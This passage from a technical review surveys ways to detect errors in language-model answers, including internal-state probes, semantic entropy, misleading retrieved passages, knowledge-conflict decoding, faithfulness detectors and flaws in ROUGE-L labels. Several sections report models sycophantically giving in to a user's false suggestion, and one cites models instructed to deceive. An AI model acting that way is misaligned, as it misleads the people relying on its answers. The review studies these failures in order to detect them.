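Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested answers that the models had generated freely, and found that much depends on which token the probe reads. Earlier studies had usually read the last token of the answer or of the prompt. But in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues used another language model to find these exact answer tokens, and probed the last of them. These are some of their AUROCs for small instruction-tuned models:

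| Token that the probe reads | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token generated | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The gain was large in every case except Llama on trivia. Detection without a probe also improved. Taking the lowest logit within the exact answer, instead of the whole response, raised Mistral's trivia AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75.

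### Carrying over to new kinds of question

All of these figures come from probes trained and tested on the same kind of question. To see how well the probes carried over to other kinds, Orgad and colleagues trained them on each of ten question sets and tested them on the other nine. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, which is chance level, but the probes generally did little better than the lowest-logit score, which needs no training. They carried over usefully only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling trivia and recalling facts about films.

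Even this may overstate how well the probes work on new tasks, because Orgad and colleagues used the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 on a new task therefore scored 0.7. This is a fair way to test whether the hidden states contain a related signal, but anyone using the probe would need labelled answers from the new task to know whether to reverse its output.

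Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, suspected that the labels were part of the problem. Whether an answer is right depends on the world, while semantic entropy depends only on the model, so it might be easier to find in the hidden states. Their probes learn to predict it as follows:

1. Generate the model's most likely answer to a question and save a hidden state.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their semantic entropy.
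3. Label the question "high" or "low", using the cut-off that leaves the least variation within the two groups.
4. Fit logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state.

Only training requires step 2, so the finished probe works from a single answer. Training requires no reference answers and can use any collection of questions.

The probes separated high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. They detected wrong answers about as well as ordinary probes did on familiar question sets. On unfamiliar sets, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of ordinary probes, depending on the model, but still lower than that of semantic entropy computed from ten samples. Kossen and colleagues suggest that ordinary probes may pick up clues that work only in one question set, such as whether a question is about a subject on which the model is weak.

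Like semantic entropy itself, these probes miss errors that the model repeats across samples, because the correct training label for such an error is "low entropy".

A single score is not much use for a long answer, because the answer may contain one wrong name and fifty right ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes. An annotation pipeline labeled names and similar entities in long texts as supported or invented, and the probes learned to predict those labels. The probes worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters and did far better than scores based on uncertainty. They improved further when training also adjusted a few extra weights in the model.

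These probes were trained only on invented entities but also detected wrong answers to math problems, which is more encouraging than the results of Orgad and colleagues. This transfer to math would be more encouraging still if the probes had been compared with the lowest logit in the answer, which reached 0.89 for Llama 3 8B on math without any training.

### Choosing tokens by their uncertainty

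Finding the exact answer tokens requires a second model. To avoid this, Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla used the original model's uncertainty to choose which tokens to probe. They computed each token's epistemic uncertainty from its logits, as in LogTokU, and tried probing the single most or least certain token. They also averaged the hidden states of several tokens, such as the five most certain ones and the last.

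They fitted logistic regressions on 70% of the labelled answers and tested them on the other 30%. They did this for the same three models as in their context experiment, on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and a set of math questions. The means below are calculated from their table and give equal weight to the nine combinations of model and question set.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, average of several tokens | 0.768 |
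| Probe, last token | 0.768 |
| Probe, exact answer tokens | 0.754 |
| Probe, one token chosen by uncertainty | 0.724 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.685 |
| LogTokU | 0.674 |
| P(True) | 0.642 |

Classifiers did no better with tokens chosen by uncertainty than with the last token. A single token chosen by uncertainty gave clearly worse results, while averaging over several tokens did about as well as using the last one. The comparison favored averaging, because Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla tried several subsets of tokens and reported the best result. Some of those subsets were fixed positions unrelated to uncertainty.

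The exact answer tokens didn't help here either, although Orgad and colleagues found that they did. One likely reason is that the prompt asked for answers "as concise as possible". When the whole response is "Hartford", the last token is part of the answer or next to it.

The last-token probe beat the mean log-probability in eight of the nine combinations, but its lead varied widely. It averaged 0.743 against 0.578 on TruthfulQA, and 0.776 against 0.692 on math. On the ordinary factual questions of TriviaQA, it averaged 0.787 against 0.785, so training a probe gained almost nothing over the log-probability, which the model already produces.

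The large lead on TruthfulQA may not come entirely from the hidden states. Probes are trained on labelled answers from the same question set, unlike the untrained scores, so a probe could learn, for example, that the model does badly on questions about superstitions. A classifier trained only on the wording of the questions would be a useful control.

The more serious gap is that these tests had no added context. Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla had shown in the same study that misleading passages produce confident errors, and they write in the abstract that the probing method "captures these shifts in model behavior". The table can't support that claim, since no answer in it followed a misleading passage. They introduce the probes as a method for cases where a model relies only on its parametric knowledge.

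### A probe tested before and after a wrong suggestion

Tran came closer to testing this directly. Qwen2.5-7B first answered trivia questions without context. The user then replied that the answer was wrong and proposed a plausible but incorrect alternative, which lowered the model's accuracy from 59% to about 44%. Tran trained the probe only on first answers. The table gives AUROCs for 195 questions, with the probe always tested on questions it had not been trained on.

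| Score | First answer | After the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Token probabilities | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |

The probe lost most of its value despite its access to the hidden states, falling almost exactly as far as the token probabilities. P(True) remained useful because it fell, by 0.85 on average, when the user had talked the model out of a right answer. The model wrote the wrong answer but gave "true" a low probability when asked whether that answer was true. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 similarly rejected claims it had just made.

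High scores for misled answers seem to explain only part of the probe's failure. Its average score for right answers that turned wrong fell by about 0.35, and its scores for answers that had been wrong all along rose by 0.27. Both figures come from a probe applied to its own training questions, which it had separated perfectly at the start, so almost any change in the hidden states would have brought the two groups' scores closer together.

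In a cleaner test, the user's second message only asked the model to answer again and offered no evidence. On questions outside the training set, the probe's score for errors that the model repeated still rose by 0.32. Tran concludes that the score tracks whether the model keeps its answer more closely than whether the answer is true. The effect also appeared in Llama-3-8B, where the rise was 0.20, but not reliably in four other models, so it doesn't hold for probes in general.

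Tran predicted in a preregistered plan that the probe would beat stated confidence after misleading persuasion. In the pilot the probe led by 0.06, too small a difference to distinguish from zero, and in the table above stated confidence is ahead.

These AUROCs come from one small model and one kind of pressure, in which Tran's user asserts a false claim without giving reasons. A retrieved passage gives reasons and looks like a source. P(True) might well do worse with a passage, since the model would reread the false claim while judging its answer.

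*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) trained a linear probe on misleading prompts to recognize answers in which a model had given in to a user's wrong suggestion. The probe worked on close paraphrases of the prompt and on new questions, including those from a new question set. When the user instead argued for the wrong answer, or objected only after the model had replied, the probe at its original threshold did no better than chance.

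A probe can still rank true statements above false ones when its threshold no longer works. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain text to statements in chat format. The probe still separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, but all its scores had shifted. Such a shift could break a system that flags every answer scoring below 0.5, but a new threshold would fix it. Tran's probe also lost its ranking, which changing the threshold cannot restore.

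### Probes that look for something other than errors

Some researchers have trained probes to detect whether the context supports an answer, rather than whether the answer is true. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) run the passage, question and answer through a second model and average its middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens. A logistic regression then predicts whether the passage supports the answer. Because the hidden states come from the second model, the method works even on answers from a commercial model whose own hidden states are unavailable. Asking the second model directly whether the passage supported the answer gave an AUROC at least 0.166 lower than the probe's in all four models tested.

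But support from the passage is the wrong thing to test for when the passage is false. A prompt that names Oliver Trump as the winner fully supports the statement "Oliver Trump is the president of the United States." A grounding probe that works as intended should therefore accept it.

A probe for conflict between the passage and the model's parametric knowledge looks more promising. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which such probes were highly accurate at layers 13 to 16 of Llama-3-8B. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) gives the model one retrieved statement at a time and predicts from the hidden state whether the statement agrees with the model's parametric knowledge. Its probe was trained on artificially edited facts and still worked on retrieved text.

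A conflict between a passage and a model's weights isn't enough to tell which is wrong. A true passage about the president who followed Joe Biden would conflict with Qwen2.5-7B's weights just as the false one does. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* favors the passage by marking conflicting statements so that the model relies on them more. This is sensible when sources are up to date, but it would make answers worse if the sources contained planted falsehoods. The same signal would be useful in both cases as a warning to check the answer.

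In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped the internal features of small models into 270 clusters and found that hallucination disturbed different clusters from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. This is a further reason to treat the two as separate problems, since a probe trained on one may not detect the other.

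### Why added context can upset a probe

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and its score measures how far a state lies along that direction. If context changes how the model arranges true and false statements in that space, the probe's direction no longer separates them.

There is good evidence that context changes how models represent truth. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared the direction from false to true with and without context, and found consistent changes in its angle and length that depended on the layer. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that statements a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can later be represented as non-factual, and vice versa. The changes mostly affected the topics under discussion, while the representations of generic facts remained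 stable. Testing a probe on unrelated facts would therefore suggest that it still works, even when it fails on claims about the topics under discussion.

Some probes still work when the prompt includes context they were not trained on. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on plain statements generalized to questions with supporting text in the prompt. Kossen and colleagues tested a semantic entropy probe on Llama 2 7B that had been trained without passages. When they added passages containing the answers, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions also fell.

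In both experiments the context was helpful, so truth, confidence and support were aligned. A false passage can lower semantic entropy even though the answer is wrong, and a probe that accurately tracks semantic entropy will then miss the error.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that only examples in which the truth differs from the other things a probe might be tracking can reveal what the probe measures. It also shows that a failed probe doesn't prove that the information has disappeared. A new probe trained on examples from mixed contexts recovered the truth perfectly in the last layer of the main model tested, but this required more training data and labelled examples of that kind.

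The obvious next experiment is to do the same for retrieved passages. The probe would be trained on questions with no passage, with a correct one and with a false one, then tested on new questions with kinds of false passage not used in training. The test should include questions the model answers correctly despite the false passage. Otherwise a probe could score well just by detecting that a passage looks doctored.

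### Truth, familiarity or difficulty

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a probe that predicts right answers mostly measures whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. A model that has read a great deal about Barack Obama may say that he studied in Chicago, which they count as right, or that he was born there, which is wrong. In both cases it draws on the same strong association. If the model has no information about a certain Brenda Johnston and says that she was born in Portland, it is guessing, and its hidden states look different from those behind either answer about Obama.

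To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the model's attention to the name of the subject and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. If they changed more than the average for right answers, the error counted as associated with the subject. Otherwise it was unassociated. Cheang and colleagues then trained and tested detectors on right answers and one kind of error at a time. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

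| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views (last row) detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe did, although they contain no information about the model or its answer. Much of a probe's performance on such questions could therefore come from measuring how famous the subject is. Page views were useless for detecting associated errors, and the probe detected them only weakly.

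Some of this overlap comes from the definition, which selects errors that depend on the subject about as strongly as right answers do. But Cheang and colleagues also found the resemblance in measurements that weren't used in the sorting. The probe still scored 0.69, well above chance, so it must detect something besides familiarity.

Associated errors made up only 16% of all errors in this data, but the figures imply a share of about 29% for the most popular subjects. Since people mostly ask about well-known things, a probe tested on obscure facts may perform worse in use than in testing.

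A probe can also pick up how difficult a question is. In Orgad and colleagues' results, a probe that read the end of the question had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 on trivia and math before the model had written anything, so it can't have been using the answer. Kossen and colleagues suspect that their probe for Llama 2 7B relied on a cruder cue in BioASQ, and did well largely by recognizing yes-or-no questions. These have few possible answers and so tend to have low semantic entropy.

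Predicting a question's difficulty helps in deciding whether to answer it. It won't help in choosing between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D as the target of sotorasib, because the question is the same for both answers. It also won't reveal a misleading passage, which can cause a wrong answer even to an easy question about a famous subject.

A better test compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty and fame constant. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. On some types of question that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, the probe's choices raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points, so a probe on the answer tokens can do more than estimate difficulty.

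In the same study, Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognize different patterns of error. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 at identifying questions to which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at identifying those to which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

The model's instructions may also affect probe results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites an experiment in which models were told to deceive, and probes followed the answer the instructions called for instead of the truth. A prompt that says to use only the supplied sources could have the same effect, because "Oliver Trump" would then be the correct answer to the task. According to the role-playing study, truth probes might also respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, and a well-written false passage makes a wrong answer more coherent and more likely.

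### Whether the model knows

Orgad and colleagues describe their result as a gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs. Their title makes the stronger claim that models know more than they show. The evidence for this claim is that the probe often found a correct answer that the model seldom gave.

The weaker reading is that the hidden states contain clues, and the classifier learns from the researchers' grades which ones matter. *Masked by Consensus* gives this reading some support. It found that a different model's hidden states usually predicted whether an answer was correct just as well as those of the model that gave it, and a prediction made from a different model's hidden states does not show that the answering model knows anything about itself.

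Evidence that a model acts on the signal would support the stronger claim. Researchers can test for this by changing the hidden states and observing the output. When Simhi and colleagues shifted the hidden states toward those of correct answers, they corrected a minority of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, so the signal has some influence on what the model writes. Tran did not change the hidden states, so the link between the probe's score and the model's tendency to keep its answer is only a correlation.

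Researchers can also train the model itself to use this signal. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, while still answering those it got right. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. A version trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new questions that led to such errors. Training worked much better for unassociated errors, which a probe could also detect more easily.

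## Comparing the answer with and without the context

A detector that examines a single answer has to find the effect of a misleading passage in one set of probabilities or hidden states. Asking the same question without the passage shows that effect more directly:

1. Ask the question alone, and record the answer and a reliability score.
2. Ask it again in a new session with the context, and record the same two things.
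3. Check whether the two answers have the same meaning.
4. Compare the two scores.

In the president example, the output probabilities did not signal the error. Comparing the two answers shows that the false claim caused it, because the model answered "Joe Biden" without the claim and "Oliver Trump" with it.

The unaided answer has to come from a separate request, because telling a model that it may use its own knowledge as well as the context isn't enough. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) took questions that two models had answered correctly unaided and put false facts in the prompt. They told the models to treat neither the context nor their own knowledge as authoritative, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered only 8.2% of the questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B only 12.0%.

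### What agreement is worth

Suppose the unaided answer is right 70% of the time, the context supports the right answer 50% of the time, and the two are independent. Both are then right on 35% of questions and both are wrong on 15%. If two wrong answers match one time in ten, the two agree on 36.5% of questions, and an answer they agree on is right about 96% of the time (35 out of 36.5).

But if two wrong answers always match, the figure is only 70%, no better than for the unaided answer. This could happen with a popular misconception, which is likely to appear both in the training data and in what a search tool retrieves. Agreement is therefore good evidence only when the two sources are unlikely to share a mistake.

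*A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much the context lowers the entropy of a model's answers, and how consistent the answers are when those given with and without the context are pooled. A small neural network combines the two measurements into one confidence score. If a model consistently gave one answer without the context and a different one with it, the pooled answers would split in half and the score should fall.

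A model that starts out unsure is a harder case. Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla found that misleading context produces confident errors, so a false passage can then lower the entropy just as a true one does. The answering rule of Youchao Zhou and colleagues has the same weakness.

### Disagreement does not show which answer is wrong

When the answers with and without context differ, one option is to keep the one with the higher token probability. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Trust or Abstain?*, using Llama 3.1 8B and five sets of questions. When only the answer with context was right, the rule chose it 87% to 94% of the time. When only the answer without context was right, the rule chose it 35% to 61% of the time, and less than half the time on four of the five sets. Context tends to raise the probability of whatever answer it supports, so the rule favors the answer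 given with context.

Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE to study such conflicts. Its questions have answers in Wikidata, a public database, and the context is a list of facts from that database. Each question comes in four versions:

| Version | Facts in the context |
|---|---|
| Clean | All the facts needed for the right answer |
| Broken | One needed fact is missing |
| Wrong branch | False facts replace the needed ones and lead to a wrong answer |
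| Competing | Both the needed facts and the false ones |

The question and the model's unaided answer are the same in all four versions, so any difference in the results comes from the context.

One of the methods they tested, AdaCAD, leans on the context whenever it changes the model's predictions. At each token it computes the logits with and without the context and combines them:

$$z=(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{context}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{unaided}}$$

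The weight $\alpha$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose the context raises the logit of a wrong name from 0 to 2.0, while the logit of a reply that the facts are insufficient stays at 2.5. The model would normally abstain, but with $\alpha=0.3$ the wrong name gets 1.3 × 2.0 = 2.6 and the other reply still gets 2.5, so the model gives the wrong name.

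The next table covers 267 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly on its own. For this test, the prompt also included wrong-branch facts. The plain reader answers from a single ordinary request. CAD is an older version of AdaCAD that fixes $\alpha$ at 1.

| Method | Wrong | Abstained | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 17.6% | 12.7% |
| CAD | 47.9% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| Plain reader | 19.9% | 68.2% | 12.0% |

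AdaCAD gave a wrong answer in 70% of cases, compared with 20% for the plain reader. But when the same questions came with clean facts, AdaCAD was right on 92.8% and the plain reader on 81.1%.

Swapping the two sets of probabilities doesn't change the divergence, so $\alpha$ can't distinguish cases where the context is wrong and the model is right from the reverse. Consistent with this, on wrong-branch questions $\alpha$ at the first token averaged 0.345 when Llama's unaided answer was right and 0.343 when it was wrong. The divergence did detect false facts to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.60.

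Amplifying the context may not account for the whole gap between 20% and 70%. CAD uses a larger $\alpha$ than AdaCAD can reach, yet it gave fewer wrong answers. The plain reader's prompt also told the model to reply "INSUFFICIENT" if neither source supported an answer, while CAD and AdaCAD ran with AdaCAD's prompts. A run with AdaCAD's prompts and $\alpha$ set to zero would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of amplification. The finding that divergence has no direction isn't affected, because it comes from the measured values of $\alpha$.

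### Calculating which answer to prefer

What's missing is an estimate of how reliable each source is. Let $m$ be the probability that the unaided answer is right, and $c$ the probability that the context supports the right answer. If the two are independent and exactly one is right, the probability that it is the context is

$$\frac{c(1-m)}{c(1-m)+m(1-c)}$$

With $m=0.7$ and $c=0.9$, this is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. If the context comes from a poorer source, with $c=0.5$, it falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.35), or 0.30. Which of the same two answers is the better choice can therefore depend on how reliable the source is.

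In practice, nobody knows that exactly one answer is right. The next table allows for both being wrong, and assumes that two wrong answers always differ:

| $m$ | $c$ | Context right | Unaided answer right | Neither right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 73% | 19% | 8% | Follow the context |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 23% | 54% | 23% | Keep the unaided answer |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 29% | 43% | 29% | Abstain |

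The last column scores a right answer as one point, a wrong answer as minus one, and abstention as zero. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average, so it is worth giving only if $p$ is above one half. In the last row, someone who assumed that one of the answers had to be right would estimate a 60% chance that the unaided answer was right, and would give it. If a wrong answer lost four points instead of one, $p$ would have to exceed 0.8, and abstaining would be best in all three rows.

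The choice of method also depends on how often the context is right. Pham and Tran score a method by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With Llama, AdaCAD scored 66.8 on clean facts and −61.5 on wrong-branch facts, while the plain reader scored 55.7 and −19.1. On a mixture of the two, each method's score is the weighted average, so AdaCAD does better only if more than about 79% of the contexts are right.

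### Where the probabilities could come from

The most direct source of estimates is a sample of the system's own traffic. Someone can grade both answers to a few hundred questions and calculate the share of each outcome among the questions where the answers differ. Those shares can replace the formula without assuming independence. The sample should separate kinds of question and source where possible. For anything that may have changed since the model's training, such as who is president, $m$ should be low however confident the model is.

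Published figures vary too much to reuse. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten passages from Google Search for each of about 1,000 questions. The model's unaided answer conflicted with the retrieved text on 19.2% of the questions. The unaided answer was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the retrieved text in 52.6%, so always preferring either source would have been wrong about half the time. The two percentages add up to 100%, which suggests that the count left out conflicts in which both were wrong.

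Zhu and colleagues found that neither the answer with context nor the answer without it was right on 18% to 57% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. When exactly one of Llama 3.1 8B's answers was right, it was the answer with context in 24% of cases on TriviaQA and 89% on one part of ConFiQA. Many of the contexts contain deliberate errors, so these percentages apply to the tests and not to ordinary searches.

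The TriviaQA figures can be used to check the formula because they resemble the second worked example. Llama answered 71.7% of the questions correctly without context and 49.3% with it. The formula predicts that when only one of the two answers is right, it is the one with context 28% of the time, close to the measured 24%. Both answers were wrong on 18.0% of questions, compared with the 14.3% expected if the errors were independent.

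An estimate of $c$ also has to measure the chance that the context supports the right answer to this question, rather than the chance that the context is true. Wang and colleagues showed with MisleadQA that a passage can be true but about another date or place.

### Systems that choose or abstain

Pham and Tran built a system that takes such an estimate as a setting. Before answering, the model writes short notes on what it knows about the question and the supplied facts, in six separate runs. A small network estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many of the runs produced it. The model then reports what the context supports and what its own knowledge supports, and a classifier estimates the probability $P$ that each candidate answer is right. For candidates that come from the context, the system adjusts this probability:

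$$\text{logit}\,P'=\text{logit}\,P+\text{logit}\,\pi-\text{logit}\,\pi_0$$

Here $\text{logit}\,P$ means $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, $\pi$ is the share of contexts expected to be right, and $\pi_0=0.25$ is that share in the training data. A context answer with a probability of 0.40 is too doubtful to give at $\pi=0.25$, but at $\pi=0.75$ its probability rises to 0.86 and the system gives it.

On the 267 questions in the earlier table, this system was right on 32.2% and wrong on 16.5%. Across all four versions of the GRACE questions, it scored 35.0 with Llama and 45.3 with Qwen, while the best of the other methods scored 27.5 and 29.4. But the system had the true value of $\pi$, which a real system would have to estimate.

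It also worked less well on new material. With Llama on ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, its answers had an average estimated probability of 0.49, but only 18% were right. Comparing two answers also can't help much when the model has no useful knowledge of its own. On legal questions that Qwen mostly got wrong unaided, the method scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader.

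*Trust or Abstain?* offers another system, SABER, which judges the two answers separately and so can reject both:

1. Save the model's hidden state for the question alone.
2. Have the model reason three times from its own knowledge and three times from the context alone.
3. Show the model each piece of reasoning, ask whether it is reliable, and save the hidden states.
4. Use two small networks to estimate from these states whether each answer is right.
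5. Give the answer with the higher estimate, or abstain if both are below 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues trained and tested SABER on about 69,000 pairs of questions and contexts for each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B, where all three methods could abstain:

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with the context | 72.9% | 36.4% |
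| Prompt warning that the document may be unreliable | 59.8% | 28.8% |
| SABER | 65.0% | 16.2% |

SABER answered more questions than the cautious prompt and made far fewer errors. But its networks had been trained on other questions from the same sets, while the prompts needed no training.

Some of SABER's success may come from learning which source to favor in each dataset. On TriviaQA, when only one of the two answers was right, it was usually the unaided one. SABER answered correctly in 98.6% of cases where only the unaided answer was right, but in 66.7% of cases where only the answer with context was right. On ConflictBank, where the answer with context was usually the right one, the figures were 88.1% and 97.0%. In all five datasets, SABER did better when the right answer came from the source that was right more often. If its networks have learned these proportions, SABER could favor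 the wrong source in a system where the proportions differ.

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) use a classifier that reads one hidden state before the model answers and predicts whether five retrieved documents support one answer, support none, or conflict. Its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models, compared with 0.33 for guessing. A classifier that saw only the words of the documents scored 0.36, so the hidden-state classifier wasn't just detecting signs of editing in the text. But with gpt-oss-20B, the best prompt did as well as the hidden-state classifier, at 0.82.

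"Conflict" here means that two documents disagree. Huq and colleagues replaced the real names with invented ones so that the models couldn't use knowledge from their training. A single false document that nothing else in the prompt contradicts would therefore count as sufficient support. The classifier could detect when a system's documents disagree, but the system would still need the model's answer without the documents to catch a falsehood that they all share.

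*I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) uses an even simpler signal. Its system, CERTA, measures how similar the question, context and answer are in meaning, and adds the result to the prompt as a level of certainty. The system was tested with two models on 30 questions, each with a relevant, an incomplete and an irrelevant context. "I don't know" replies rose from 106 with ordinary retrieval to 149 with one version of CERTA. The experiment's design implies 180 runs for each method, although the text gives 240.

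Only six of the 30 questions were factual, and none of the contexts was false. Similarity is also a poor measure of truth. In one example, a question about government surveillance came with a passage about emotional intimacy, and the average similarity was still 0.47. A relevant passage on another question scored 0.59. A false passage on exactly the right subject would probably score higher than either. CERTA's dashboard has an option to fall back on parametric knowledge when certainty is low, but the experiment didn't test it.

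After a system chooses a source, it may still have to make the model use that source. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, do this by adding a vector to one hidden state or subtracting it. The vector is the average difference between the states for a question alone and for the same question with a conflicting passage. On questions with altered passages, adding it raised the share of answers from Llama 3.1 8B's parametric knowledge from 33.7% to 56.8%, and subtracting it raised the share that followed the passage from 49.4% to 55.5%. The vector can't be used to determine which source is right.

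### Detectors of unfaithfulness to the source

Many detectors for retrieval systems, like the grounding probes described earlier, look for answers that depart from their source. They would have had nothing to flag when Google's search engine advised people in May 2024 to add glue to pizza sauce. As Pham and Tran recount, that advice was faithful to its source, a joke in a retrieved forum thread.

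Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built one of the best-known detectors of this type. For each of the model's attention heads, of which every layer has several, it compares the average attention to a token of the context with the average attention to a token of the answer so far:

$$\text{lookback ratio}=\frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}}+A_{\text{answer}}}$$

If the averages are 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio is 0.75. A logistic regression on the ratios from all the attention heads predicts whether a stretch of text is faithful. Its AUROC was 0.912 on answers to questions, and 0.853 when the researchers applied the same classifier to summaries. Both scores are for stretches of text with known boundaries. With fixed windows of eight tokens, the AUROC on summaries fell to 0.661. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring new models through their attention, still describes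 the ratio as predictive of such errors.

Chuang and colleagues study cases where the context contains the correct facts, so answers unfaithful to it are usually wrong, and a method that detects unfaithfulness also tends to detect errors. When the context is false, a model that copies it may get a good score for a wrong answer because it attends closely to the context.

*ReDeEP* (2024) could make this problem worse, because it also counts reliance on parametric knowledge against an answer. Its score for a token adds up measures $P$ of how much certain feed-forward layers contribute from parametric knowledge, and subtracts measures $E$ of how much certain attention heads use the context:

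$$H=\sum \alpha P-\sum \beta E$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, and a high score indicates a hallucination. *SEReDeEP* (2025), a follow-up that adds semantic entropy, likewise attributes hallucinations in retrieval systems to models using the context too little and depending too much on parametric knowledge.

The false passage gave Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997 as \$5.15 instead of \$4.25. If both weights are 1 and there is one measure of each kind, a model that copies \$5.15 might have $P=0.2$ and $E=0.8$, for a score of −0.6. A model that ignores the passage and recalls \$4.25 might have $P=0.7$ and $E=0.3$, for a score of 0.4. With these invented but plausible values, the detector would pass the wrong answer and flag the right one.

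## Checking whether a detector works

ReDeEP and Lookback Lens can do well in a test where every passage is correct, but that result doesn't show how they perform when a passage is false. Many published AUROCs have similar gaps. The labels are the first place to look for them, because a labeling mistake affects everything that follows.

### Labels that depend on length

Many studies label answers by counting the words they share with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If that sequence has $k$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $m$, the score is

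$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2k}{n+m}$$

A typical rule accepts an answer if its word overlap with the reference answer scores at least 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) gives examples where this rule mislabels answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so this correct answer scores only 2/13, or 0.15, and is labelled "wrong". Another model's incorrect answer, "23 episodes", scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and is labelled "right".

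When the reference is a single word, any answer of six words or more scores below 0.3. The correctness labels therefore depend partly on answer length, and any detector score that rises or falls with length will seem to detect errors.

Janiak and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by testing the same answers with two sets of labels, one from ROUGE-L and one from GPT-4o mini acting as a judge. These are AUROCs for Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches:

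| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Effective rank and EigenScore both measure how spread out a model's hidden states are. Treating longer answers as less reliable beat every detector in the study when the labels came from ROUGE-L. Switching to judge labels moved semantic entropy from last to first among the five methods compared here.

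By ROUGE-L, Mistral answered 7.8% of the questions correctly, and by the judge's labels 39.0%. At least four in five of the answers that the judge accepted must therefore have had the ROUGE-L label "wrong". (The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is perplexity's fall of 0.268 divided by the lower AUROC. As a share of the original AUROC, the fall is 31%.)

Three people also read 200 of the answers, and the judge agreed with them far more often than ROUGE-L did. Janiak and colleagues had picked answers that the judge and ROUGE-L labeled differently. This is a good way to study how ROUGE-L fails, but it doesn't show how often the judge is wrong overall.

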